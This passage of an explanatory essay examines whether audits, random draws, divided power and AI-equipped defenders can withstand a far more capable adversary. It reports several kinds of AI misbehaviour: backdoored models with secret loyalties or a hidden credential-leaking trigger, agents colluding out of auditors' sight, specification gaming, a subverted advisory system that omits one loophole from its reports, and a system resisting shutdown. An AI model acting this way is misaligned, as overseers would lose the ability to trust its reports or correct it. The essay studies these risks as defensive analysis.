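3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18. If it is for anyone else, they multiply by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. They ignore invalid ballots.
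4. They keep drawing until the score passes 9.9, which confirms the result, or falls below 0.011, which sends them to a full hand count.

The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the reported winner really got only half the votes, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the game is fair. Someone who starts a fair game with 1 euro and can't borrow has at most about a 10% chance of ever reaching 9.9 euros. If the reported winner got less than half, the game is worse than fair and the chance is lower. The adversary can choose how many votes to falsify and where, but it can't make the game favourable without giving its candidate more real votes.

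Auditors often draw ballots in rounds and decide after each how many more to take. In *PROVIDENCE*, Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2023) prove that their method keeps its risk limit even if an adversary, such as a corrupt auditor, chooses the size of each later round after seeing the earlier samples.

If the reported result is right, the average number of ballots a ballot-polling audit needs is roughly

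$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit and $m$ is the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's, as *DiffSum* (2015) defines it. In a contest with two candidates and a risk limit of 5%, this gives the following figures.

| Result | Margin $m$ | Average ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 0.20 | 150 |
| 55% to 45% | 0.10 | 600 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | 0.05 | 2,400 |
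| 50.5% to 49.5% | 0.01 | 60,000 |

For a 60–40 result and a 10% risk limit, the approximation in *ClipAudit* (2017) gives 115 ballots, fairly close to the average of 119 in simulations. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed, but most large elections aren't that close. In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) calculated the expected sample for 255 state contests in presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

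Auditors can check a close contest with far fewer ballots if the voting system records how it read each one, because they can compare those records with the paper. At a margin of 5% and a risk limit of 10%, Lindeman and Stark's comparison method needs 96 ballots if auditors find no errors, while ballot polling needs about 1,800. In 2011, auditors in Merced County, California, used the comparison method to confirm the winners of two city contests by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots.

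### Paper that voters have checked

An audit compares the reported result with the paper ballots, so it can't detect fraud that changed the ballots too. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, an audit may be "mere theater". They prefer hand-marked ballots, because voters may not check what a machine prints for them.

Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested this in a mock election in Michigan, reported in 2020. Their machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Only 6.6% of participants who weren't prompted to check their ballots told a poll worker that something was wrong. In a real election, an audit would have confirmed the altered votes.

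Georgia's voting machines print a list of the voter's choices beside a QR code, and the scanner counts the code, which people can't read. Auditors who read the printed list would notice if the codes differed from it, but not if the machine had changed both and the voter hadn't noticed. According to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026), legislators voted to end the use of QR codes in the official count by July 2026, then extended the deadline to January 2027.

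The draw must also come after officials have committed to the results and listed where every ballot is. An adversary who knew beforehand which 300 ballots the auditors would pull could leave those alone and change any others. Auditors therefore generate the random numbers in public after the count, often with dice. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) adds that observers must be able to see every ballot in the sample.

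### Audits in American elections

The United States has no national standard for election audits. The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists 16 states that use risk-limiting audits in some form as of June 2026. Only seven require them: Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. The others allow, pilot or conduct the audits without requiring them. Connecticut will begin requiring them in 2027.

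Their guarantees vary in strength. The National Conference of State Legislatures reports that Georgia's law capped the risk at 8% in 2024 and 6% in 2026, and will cap it at 5% from 2028. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that Georgia's counties hand-counted over a million ballots to audit 20 contests after the November 2026 elections. That is far more than the formula suggests for most contests, partly because counties that audit whole batches must count every ballot in each batch they draw.

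Pennsylvania audited only the race for governor that month because it was the only contested statewide race, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Counties separately recount a sample of at least 2% of their ballots, or 2,000 if that is fewer, but this sample has no risk limit. An adversary who wanted to control the state legislature could falsify only a few close district contests. Auditors could reduce this danger by also auditing some district contests chosen at random each year.

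### How little the proofs cover

Several guarantees in this section hold no matter how intelligent the adversary is. A bidder acting alone in Vickrey's auction can't gain by lying, however well he forecasts the other bids, and neither can a voter acting alone under the random ballot or the median rule. A vote buyer can't reward people for voting his way if nothing reveals how they voted. If the paper ballots are a reliable record of the votes and the audit sample is drawn honestly, an audit with a 5% risk limit misses a wrong result at most 5% of the time.

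But each guarantee covers only one kind of move, and a more intelligent adversary is better at finding others. It can get two voters to misstate their preferences together, or nominate the options they vote on. It can pay opponents who it predicts would stay home for 50 euros, or persuade voters before they reach the booth. If it persuades enough of them, its candidate will win with secret ballots and a correct count, and a perfect audit will confirm the result.

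## Doubts that rules can hold, and the case for AI-equipped defenders

An adversary could get round every defence described so far. Some people conclude that no human institution can withstand an adversary that models it far better than its members do, so the only safe course is to stop such an adversary from existing or from getting near the institution. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, agrees that every set of rules has gaps, but he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run because defenders can search for the gaps first.

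### Oversight that fails all at once

Rost, who argues that theories of government assume roughly comparable minds, also explains how oversight would break down if minds were not comparable. He divides accountability into transparency (overseers can see what an agency did and why), answerability (they can make it justify itself) and sanctions (they can punish or replace the people in charge). In ordinary government, one of these can fail while the others still work. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else.

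Suppose the legislature instead gives the job to an AI system that models the economy far better than any legislator or staff economist can. Nobody can follow the reasoning it publishes, and the committee can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The legislature can threaten to switch it off but doesn't know when it should, and the system may be able to prevent that. Transparency, answerability and sanctions all fail because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's work for themselves.

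Rost objects to having legislators judge the system by its results alone, because a system that models them well can anticipate and influence the measures they will use. They could look for better measures, but they lack the understanding needed to judge those too.

Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" once overseers can no longer judge well enough to keep the checks working, which makes his conclusion partly true by definition. He also considers the objection that a superhuman system was bound to fail his standards because they come from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks largely meet the standard for accountability.

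He thinks designers could solve two of the problems with familiar methods. Relying on a single system is dangerous, but several systems with different aims could check one another. A successful system will also tend to take on more tasks, because legislatures hand them over or it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and wins approval afterwards. An independent body could enforce written limits on what the system may do.

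Existing limits of this kind can be weak. If national parliaments with a third of the allotted votes object that a proposed EU law belongs at national level, the European Commission must review the proposal but may still go ahead with it. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments triggered such a review for the first time. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it.

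The system Rost considers at least tries to do its job, whereas an outside attacker has no mandate that anyone could limit and reports to nobody. His argument still applies when officials must judge what the attacker sends them. Three agencies that read the same expertly misleading safety study may all approve it, even if they share no staff or budget. But a clerk who counts votes or rolls dice doesn't have to understand the adversary.

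### Moves outside the model

A mathematical guarantee covers a game with a fixed list of moves, and sceptics expect a far more intelligent adversary to make one that isn't on it. Schneier gives examples of AI systems that did this while merely trying to score well. In one simulation, a system meant to run to a distant finish line made itself very tall and fell across it. A robot vacuum cleaner meant to stop bumping into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. A human engineer who did the equivalent would know he was cheating, but Schneier writes that an AI system has no "conception of the box" it is thinking outside.

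The size of the problem depends on how likely such a move is and how much harm it does. Suppose an inspector's random visits hold her average loss to $v$ against every move on her list. If the adversary finds an unlisted move with probability $\varepsilon$, and that move costs the public $M$, her average loss is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon M .$$

If $v = 0.75$, as in the earlier example with two sites, and $M = 30$, the limit is about 1.04 when the adversary finds an unlisted move 1% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and about 15.4 when it finds one 50% of the time. The minimax theorem fixes only $v$, while $\varepsilon$ presumably grows with the adversary's intelligence.

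This doesn't prove that a useful unlisted move exists in any particular case. Designers can also make such moves rarer by keeping a procedure short, simple and public. A dice roll in front of observers offers fewer openings than a six-month consultation with thousands of submissions.

### Rules that can't foresee every case

Economists reach a similar conclusion about contracts. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) defines *complete contracts* as those that specify a reward for every possible action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short because nobody can describe every contingency, and writing and enforcing a contract that covered them all would cost too much. If thirty yes-or-no facts could matter to a chemical plant's permit, the drafters would have to consider $2^{30}$ combinations, more than a billion.

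*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give AI systems to incomplete contracts. It argues that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. A permit may require the plant to run its filter without saying that the fumes must pass through it, but the manager and the court both understand that requirement. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes complete contracts as infeasible for AI systems.

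An adversary may understand the missing terms perfectly and ignore them. A court can enforce them afterwards, but it has to use its discretion, and an adversary with better models may be able to predict how it will do so.

Lawmakers can instead forbid everything they haven't specifically allowed. Schneier discusses this approach in his speech *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023), citing aircraft and medicines as examples of strict regulation. A default ban stops moves that nobody foresaw, provided officials recognise them as new. But it also stops harmless inventions until someone approves them, and an adversary can still misuse whatever is allowed. Schneier thinks even this much precaution is no longer enough when one breach can have global effects.

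### Limiting the adversary instead

Someone who finds these arguments convincing will want to limit what the adversary can reach or become. An institution can cut the channels through which the adversary could influence officials, as courts do when they sequester a jury. If the polity itself uses the AI system, Rost suggests confining it to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

Limiting how capable the adversary can become means not building superhuman AI. Rost treats this prevention as a complement to governance. He reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. A ban, like other rules, has gaps, and a company can try to capture its enforcers. But until a superhuman system exists, the enforcers face only opponents with minds comparable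 to their own, even if those opponents use AI for help. A ban does nothing about a foreign state or large firm that already predicts a legislature better than its members do.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues are more hopeful about institutions in *Institutional AI* (2026). They propose governing groups of AI agents by monitoring them as they work and rewarding or penalizing what they do, so that obeying the rules becomes each agent's best choice. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what monitors can observe and which actions are penalized. This could suit an online market whose operator can exclude or fine agents, but it would not cover an adversary that works from outside the market by lobbying whoever writes the penalties.

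### What intelligence can't supply

Some limits on an adversary remain however intelligent it becomes. It can't know the result of a fair dice roll in advance. It also can't do better than the value of a zero-sum game against an opponent who plays the minimax strategy. For example, it can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses unless it can act outside the game.

The available evidence also limits how accurate predictions can be. Suppose 80% of judges with a certain record would uphold a permit, and nothing an outsider can see distinguishes them from the other 20%. The best possible forecaster always predicts "uphold" and is right 80% of the time. A mediocre forecaster might improve from 70% to 80% by thinking harder, but getting beyond 80% takes new evidence. The adversary will therefore want the judge's emails and medical records, and keeping them private limits how accurately even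 a perfect reasoner can predict the ruling.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds a limit on prediction from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow quickly. In a game of pinball, according to AI Impacts, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve collisions multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would add only about four predictable collisions.

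*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts such limits but denies that they would stop an AI system from outsmarting humanity. In a discussion of AI Impacts' essay, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. To win a committee vote, for example, an adversary needn't forecast the debate if it can offer enough members what they already want. Nobody has shown that committees are nearly as chaotic as pinball. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, also stress how hard prediction is, but they say their claims are more likely true than false, not proven.

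### Schneier's hackers

In the Ash Center interview *Hacking to harm and heal democracy*, Schneier defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Japanese legislators, for example, have used "ox walking", walking to vote so slowly that the vote never happens. In 1975, someone brought a six-wheeled car to a Formula One track because the rules didn't limit the number of wheels, and officials soon closed that gap. The people in charge of a system can always patch a hack or accept it as part of the system. Schneier told Berghel in *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)* that "any system of rules will have vulnerabilities".

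In his view, AI changes the speed, scale and scope of hacking. An AI system could find loopholes faster than accountants do, and millions of copies could exploit them at once. The damage also spreads further as institutions let AI systems decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a later essay on his website, adds sophistication and notes that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker even if it excels at only one of the four.

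In 2021, Schneier thought that vague rules gave some protection for the time being, because AI systems needed formal rules, a clear goal and feedback on their performance. He therefore considered tax codes and financial markets the most likely targets. He is less cautious in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), which discusses an AI model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and has fixed them. Schneier expects such models to be equally effective on tax codes and on food and environmental rules. He is confident that the major investment banks are already secretly searching tax codes this way, but offers no evidence.

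Mozilla's repairs illustrate the advantage defenders get from searching first. Suppose a draft tax law has 100 loopholes, ranked from easiest to hardest to find. The finance ministry's AI system finds the easiest 90, and the drafters close them before the law takes effect. An adversary with an equally good system then finds none, and one whose system can find the easiest 95 has five to use instead of 95. This is a large improvement but not an intelligence-independent guarantee, because the number left over grows with the adversary's lead. An adversary that needs only one loophole may do almost as well as before. Schneier himself expects defenders to remove only the easily findable vulnerabilities.

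Laws already in force are harder to protect. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, Schneier writes, but a country usually takes years to amend its tax code. Lobbyists also work to keep loopholes open. His example is the American tax treatment of carried interest, the share of profits that investment managers receive, which has survived several administrations' attempts to change it. According to *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, attackers will concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably patch, and old statutes look vulnerable for the same reason.

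The Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* argues that testing new tax laws in advance will at least force legislators to debate the loopholes, though they may not close them. Schneier also suggests using AI to expose "micro-legislation", small clauses that quietly benefit a particular person or group.

He wants governments to be able to repair old rules much faster during the dangerous years before those rules catch up. But if a legislature can change a rule in a day, an adversary that captures it for a day can open a loophole. Delays and vetoes exist to prevent this.

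### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Giving governments better AI also raises the question of who controls it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to obey them. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer face that restraint. A company executive could also build *secret loyalties* into AI systems, so that they pass every test and serve him later. A small group with exclusive access to superhuman strategic advice could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

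Some of Forethought's safeguards apply the separation of powers to AI. No single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Armies should buy from several suppliers that do not all depend on one AI project, since that project could subvert all their products. Within an AI company, different teams should control different stages of development. Staff should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places to detect later tampering. Security has to hold against the most senior executives, because they are the most likely to demand access that bypasses it.

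Other proposals would directly reduce the gap in predictive ability. Forethought wants developers to share strategic and forecasting abilities with the public where possible. If that is too dangerous, it wants legislators from several parties, auditors and regulators to get the same access as the head of state and the developer's executives. A parliamentary committee could then ask how a minister might exploit a bill, using a system as good as the minister's.

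Forethought also recommends training AI systems to obey the law, which raises the problem of incomplete contracts. If a system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those intentions may be hidden from everyone else. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to seize power. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole that nobody anticipated. Forethought doesn't choose between these options, but recommends a very large search for troublesome cases in advance.

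Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies without their agreement, and partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

### Trusting the defenders' AI

A tax lawyer can fairly easily check a loophole that an AI system reports, but has nothing to check if the system leaves it out. An adversary that has subverted a parliament's system could let it report 300 real loopholes and omit the one the adversary plans to use, and the staff would trust the system more because of its excellent record.

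Subversion of this kind is already possible on a small scale. In October 2026, Schneier's blog quoted researchers who had built a coding model that handled ordinary requests normally but leaked a project's credentials when given a hidden trigger. Forethought warns that if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, its audits will be unreliable, because the AI systems doing them may have secret loyalties.

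A parliament could have a second system from another supplier review the same bill. As with duplicated agencies, this helps much only if the two fail independently. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents in simulated markets colluded without being told to, and warn that audits of single agents can't detect this. The parliament's two systems might likewise develop a shared aim that nobody gave them, and the adversary might share it if it is also an AI system.

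### Four disputes about facts

Random inspection, sortition and election audits depend on draws that nobody can rig, predict or see early. If institutions can hold such draws, the mathematical limits apply even to a superhuman adversary that follows the rules of the game. A sceptic has to show that the adversary can compromise the dice, the computer or the people who carry out the result.

Supporters of divided power disagree with Rost about whether checks stay independent. If every misleading study that fools one body also fools the others, three bodies protect the public no better than one. Giving each body its own AI adviser helps only if the advisers don't all miss the same things.

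Schneier's optimism depends on how fast institutions can repair their rules. If AI systems find 200 loopholes a year and a legislature closes 150, the number still open grows by 50 a year, even if the defenders know about every one. A legislature that could close 250 a year would eventually clear the backlog.

People also disagree about whether insiders or outsiders are the greater danger. Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, so it would share powerful tools widely, while someone more worried about foreign states or criminals would restrict access to the tools. A parliament with a system that finds loopholes has to decide whether to let the opposition, the press and the public use it too.

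## Whether a lottery can be rigged or predicted

If an adversary can learn the result of a draw early, a lottery may protect the public less than a fixed rule would.

Take the inspector with two sites again. A breach she misses costs the public 3 at site A and 1 at site B, and by visiting A at random three days in four she holds the adversary's average gain to 0.75. Now suppose a clerk in her office tells the adversary the result of each draw. On the 75% of days when she goes to A, it breaches B and gains 1. On the other 25%, it breaches A and gains 3:

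$$0.75\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 3 = 1.5 .$$

If she had guarded A every day and told everyone so, the adversary would have gained only 1.

If the clerk leaks a share $q$ of the draws, the average loss is $0.75(1+q)$, which exceeds 1 once $q$ is above one third. An inspector who suspects that he leaks more than that should stop drawing lots and guard A.

Poor mixing can reveal part of a draw even if no clerk leaks it. Suppose A comes up 65% of the time on half the days and 85% of the time on the rest, and the adversary can tell which days are which. It gains an average of 1.05 by attacking A on the 65% days and 0.85 by attacking B on the 85% days, or 0.95 overall. The records would still show A coming up 75% of the time.

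### Capsules that nobody stirred

On 1 December 1969, the American government drew birthdays from a bowl to set the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reprints a newspaper account of the preparations. Two officers put the January dates into capsules, placed them in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They added the February capsules, pushed the two months together, and repeated this through December. So the January capsules went through eleven rounds of mixing and the December capsules only one. A colonel shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. At the ceremony, officials poured the capsules into a deep bowl, didn't stir them, and drew mostly from the top.

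*Nonrandom Risk* (Starr 1997) reports that 109 of the first 183 dates drawn came from the second half of the year and 74 from the first. A fair draw would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 2,000 times. Nobody seems to have intended it, but someone who had watched the loading and pouring could have guessed which birthdays would tend to come up early.

The government had made a similar mistake in 1940. Officials emptied 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about 100, roughly in order, and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too small to reach deep enough. According to Fienberg, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in $1.5\times10^{41}$ attempts. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that Venice was avoiding this problem when it drew 30 men from the Great Council and then nine from the 30,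 because 30 balls are much easier to mix in an urn than 480.

For the next draft lottery, in July 1970, officials drew dates from one drum and call-up positions from another. Mixing either drum properly was enough to make the pairing random. Starr quotes the statistician David Moore, who called the new procedure "awful" but "random", and Starr's half-year count for that draw shows no sign of bias.

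### The boy outside St Mark's

Thorough mixing doesn't help if the person drawing the lots is dishonest. Until 1328, an oligarch drew the lots when Venice elected a Doge. The city then gave the job to a boy, presumably because an oligarch might not draw fairly. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica, then chose the first boy he saw.

In Venice's elections for doge, everyone knew when and where the boy who drew the lots would be chosen. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to favour its members and sent him there at the right moment. They think this was probably the easiest way to attack the election, though they cite no case of anyone trying it. They suggest having several oligarchs choose the meeting place at the last minute, and perhaps letting others object to a boy who seemed biased.

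### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, whose random number generators served 37 American states and territories, according to Fortune (2015). He also wrote the program that picked the winning numbers.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes a program file that an analyst found on three of the association's machines. The file behaved normally except after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. At those times, the machine calculated its starting values from known facts, such as its own name and how many numbers the game used, so anyone who knew the full method could work out the winning numbers in advance. The analyst recreated the conditions of four draws held between December 2007 and December 2010, and the machines produced the same numbers that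 had won.

The association had submitted its software for outside checks, but not the altered file. Tipton's accomplice, Robert Rhodes, told investigators that Tipton had made the altered file match the genuine one in size and checksum, a short number calculated from a file to reveal changes.

Statistical tests like Starr's would almost certainly have missed the fraud. It affected only four of roughly 300 draws in those three years, and the winning numbers in those four looked as random as any others.

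Tipton was caught because he had to collect a prize. In December 2010 he bought a Hot Lotto ticket in Iowa that won $16.5 million six days later. FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* explains that officials tossed a coin before each draw to choose between two machines. The coin toss would not help if both machines were rigged, and nobody could check them because staff had routinely wiped both before the investigation. The lottery refused to pay the people who came forward with the ticket. In 2014 investigators released a recording of the purchase, and an employee of the Maine lottery identified Tipton.

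A computer programmer admitted rigging lottery computers to cheat four states out of $2.2 million, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison, according to The Journal's *Computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*. WMAR reports that an Iowa prosecutor was certain investigators had found all the rigged jackpots. Someone who rigged an inspection lottery would be harder to catch, because a plant that avoids a visit doesn't have to come forward to claim a prize.

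### Courts that draw judges by computer

Many courts assign cases at random so that litigants can't pick a judge, and Bulgaria's courts have repeatedly come under suspicion. In November 2014, the country's Supreme Judicial Council looked into how a judge was assigned a bank's insolvency case. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that the Sofia City Court blamed an internet fault for not sending the council the record of the draw. The council found no evidence of such a fault.

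Bivol, an investigative news site, reported that one lay juror had received 24 of a senior judge's 27 cases at the same court. It says a council report confirmed its findings. If the figures are right, chance can't explain them, but they don't show whether someone wanted to influence verdicts or a clerk kept calling a juror who was always free.

The Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria (2020) announced an investigation into the national system for allocating court cases. An audit had found serious weaknesses, including one that let a user at one court allocate cases at another, and the logs contained signs that someone had tried to manipulate the system. These findings are good evidence that an insider could have rigged the draw, but weaker evidence that anyone did. According to Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another*, Bulgaria drew one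 of 22 judges by lot, in front of journalists, to investigate its prosecutor general.

### Public dice and coins

A draw with physical objects in front of witnesses has no software to alter. The inspector could toss two coins and go to site B only if both land heads, which gives B its 25%. Witnesses have to see the whole procedure, and the inspectorate has to publish beforehand what each result means. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that two heads meant A.

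Biased coins can still produce a fair result. Von Neumann suggested tossing a coin twice, counting heads-tails as "heads" and tails-heads as "tails", and starting again if both tosses match. If the coin lands heads with probability $h$, both orders have probability $h(1-h)$, so they are equally likely. This assumes that the bias stays the same and that one toss doesn't affect the next, so it doesn't protect against someone who controls each toss.

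Public dice work well for election audits, where the roll comes after the count, but poorly for the inspector, because the plant manager could watch the draw and switch on his filter before she arrives. She needs a result that stays secret until then and that outsiders can check later.

### One honest number is enough

People who don't trust one another can still produce a random number together. Suppose the inspectorate, the plant owners' association and an environmental group each choose a number from 0 to 3. They add the numbers, divide the sum by 4 and keep the remainder. If the remainder is 0, the inspector goes to B. Otherwise, she goes to A.

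If the environmental group picks its number $x$ at random, and the others choose theirs without knowing it, then whatever their total $t$,

$$P(x+t \equiv r \pmod 4)=\tfrac14 \quad\text{for each } r = 0,1,2,3 .$$

One honest participant is therefore enough, even if the other two conspire. But if the association speaks last, after hearing a 2 and a 3, it can say 3, which makes the total 8 and sends the inspector to B.

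*Commit-and-reveal* prevents this by making everyone choose before anyone speaks. Manuel Blum described a version in 1981 for a divorced couple who want to toss a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. With three participants, it can work like this:

1. Each participant chooses a number and attaches a long random string to it.
2. Each puts the number and string through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint.
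3. When all three fingerprints are public, everyone reveals their number and string.
4. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprints to check that nobody has switched numbers, and then add up the total.

Without the random strings, the association could calculate the fingerprints of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and see which one the environmental group had published.

The fingerprint has to hide the number and stop its owner from changing it. With ordinary hash functions, both properties depend on nobody having found a mathematical shortcut, and a far more intelligent adversary might find one. Cryptographers can make either property hold against unlimited computing power, but they have proved that two people who exchange only ordinary digital messages can't have both at once. Putting the numbers in sealed envelopes on a table in public view avoids the mathematics but requires someone to guard the envelopes.

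### The power to walk away

The last participant to reveal a number learns the result before anyone else and can refuse to reveal if he dislikes it. Suppose the association wants the inspector at B. If the total sends her to A, its representative claims to have lost his random string, and the group has to draw again. His chance of getting B rises from 25% to

$$1-0.75^2 \approx 43.8\% .$$

An accomplice who always breaches A would then gain 1.31 on average, again more than if she had always guarded A. Adding up the numbers without the missing one wouldn't help, because the representative could still pick the better of two random totals.

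In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that no exchange of messages can completely remove this kind of influence if half or more of the participants may cheat. The group can require a deposit from each participant, who loses it by refusing to reveal their number. This works if the deposit is worth more to the participant than the result. The group can also use Shamir's method to split every number into shares, so that any three of five participants can recover a number its owner withholds. But three conspirators could then read everyone's numbers early, so one honest participant is no longer enough.

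Another remedy is to put the total through a calculation that takes, say, an hour on the fastest available computer. The last participant then has to decide whether to reveal their number before anyone can know the result. This works only if the adversary has neither a much faster machine nor a shortcut for the calculation.

### Randomness beacons

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. The American standards agency NIST launched one in 2013 that publishes a 512-bit number every minute. An institution can announce on Monday that it will use the number published at noon on Friday, and anyone can check that it did. But users have to trust the operator not to choose the number or look at it early.

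The League of Entropy, a group of companies and universities, launched a beacon in 2019 that spreads this trust among its members. They produce each number jointly, and any large enough subset of them gets the same number, so one member can't change the result by refusing to take part. The adversary would need to control a subset that large or break the cryptography.

The inspector can combine a beacon with a secret. In January, her office draws a secret number from 0 to 3 for every day of the year and publishes the numbers' fingerprints. At seven each morning, she adds that day's secret number to the beacon's latest number, and the remainder after dividing by 4 determines where she goes. The plant manager can see the beacon but can't work out her destination without the secret number. Even a corrupt clerk who knows that number can't tell the manager tonight where she will go tomorrow, because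 the beacon hasn't published its number yet. In December the office reveals the secret numbers, so anyone can check where she should have gone and spot skipped visits like those in Rajasthan.

The clerk can still telephone the manager at one minute past seven, but the call will come too late if the filter takes two hours to start and the inspector arrives in one.

### When only a few panels are possible

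An honest draw can still be fairly predictable if it has few possible results. Widely used software for selecting citizens' assemblies has this weakness, according to de Azevedo and Gölz. It makes volunteers' chances as close to equal as possible, but it draws from a small set of panels even though vastly more would meet the quotas. An adversary who obtained the volunteers' details could run the same software and might learn which people tend to be selected together.

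Some organisers use software to prepare a list of perhaps 1,000 panels, then pick one in public with a lottery machine. Spectators can see that nobody chose the winning panel, but once the list is public, the remaining draw is no more random than ten coin tosses. An adversary who sees the list a week early can first target the volunteers who appear on the most panels.

De Azevedo and Gölz's method makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, so the outcome is as unpredictable as the quotas allow until the list of panels for the draw exists. Publishing that list narrows the possible outcomes to the panels on it. Organisers could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the draw and the list itself afterwards, though the staff who prepared it would know its contents.

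### What would settle it

A long record of random-looking results can't prove that a draw is honest, since Tipton's rigged machines had one. Outsiders need to be able to check each result from inputs that the institution couldn't change after committing to them. The draw also has to happen after the adversary's last chance to act on the result.

A lottery must pass two tests. An adversary must be unable to predict or rig the draw, and unable to exploit the result after learning it. An election audit that rolls dice in public to choose which ballots to check can pass both. A random plant inspection passes the second if the inspector can arrive before a tip-off helps the plant. A citizens' assembly can pass the first but not the second, because the adversary can still approach its members after the draw.

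## Whether separate checks fail together

An adversary that waits until a panel has been drawn still has to win over most of its members. A larger panel is harder to capture if its members give way or resist for different reasons, but adding members doesn't help if the same argument works on all of them. The same is true of vetoes, duplicated inspectorates and AI advisers.

Take three checks that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, as in the earlier example of three vetoes. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from something that defeats all three at once, such as a misleading study they all rely on. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, $\beta$. If $p$ is each check's failure rate, the chance that all three fail is approximately

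$$\beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^3 = 0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 1.07\% .$$

That is almost eleven times as high as 0.1%, even though nine in ten of each check's failures are still independent. A fourth check lowers the total only to about 1.01%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%. Rost's claim that every form of accountability collapses once overseers can't judge the work describes the extreme case, in which $\beta$ is 1.

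The board of nine has the same problem. With 30% of the pool captured, it had a captured majority 9.9% of the time. If the adversary also has a 10% chance of finding one argument that sways every member, the board's chance of failure rises to about 19%. Expanding the board to 25 lowers that to about 12%, but even a board of a thousand would fail 10% of the time.

Checks can also fail together without any shared influence, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 80% of cases are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each check misses half of the other 20%. Each check still misses 10% of cases overall, but all three miss $0.2\cdot 0.5^3 = 2.5\%$. In 1985, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in software. If $\theta$ is the chance that a check misses a particular case, two checks both miss with probability

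$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

so they fail together more often the more the cases vary in difficulty. These figures assume that cases arrive at random. An adversary would send only hard ones, and the three checks would all miss 12.5% of those.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were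 told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

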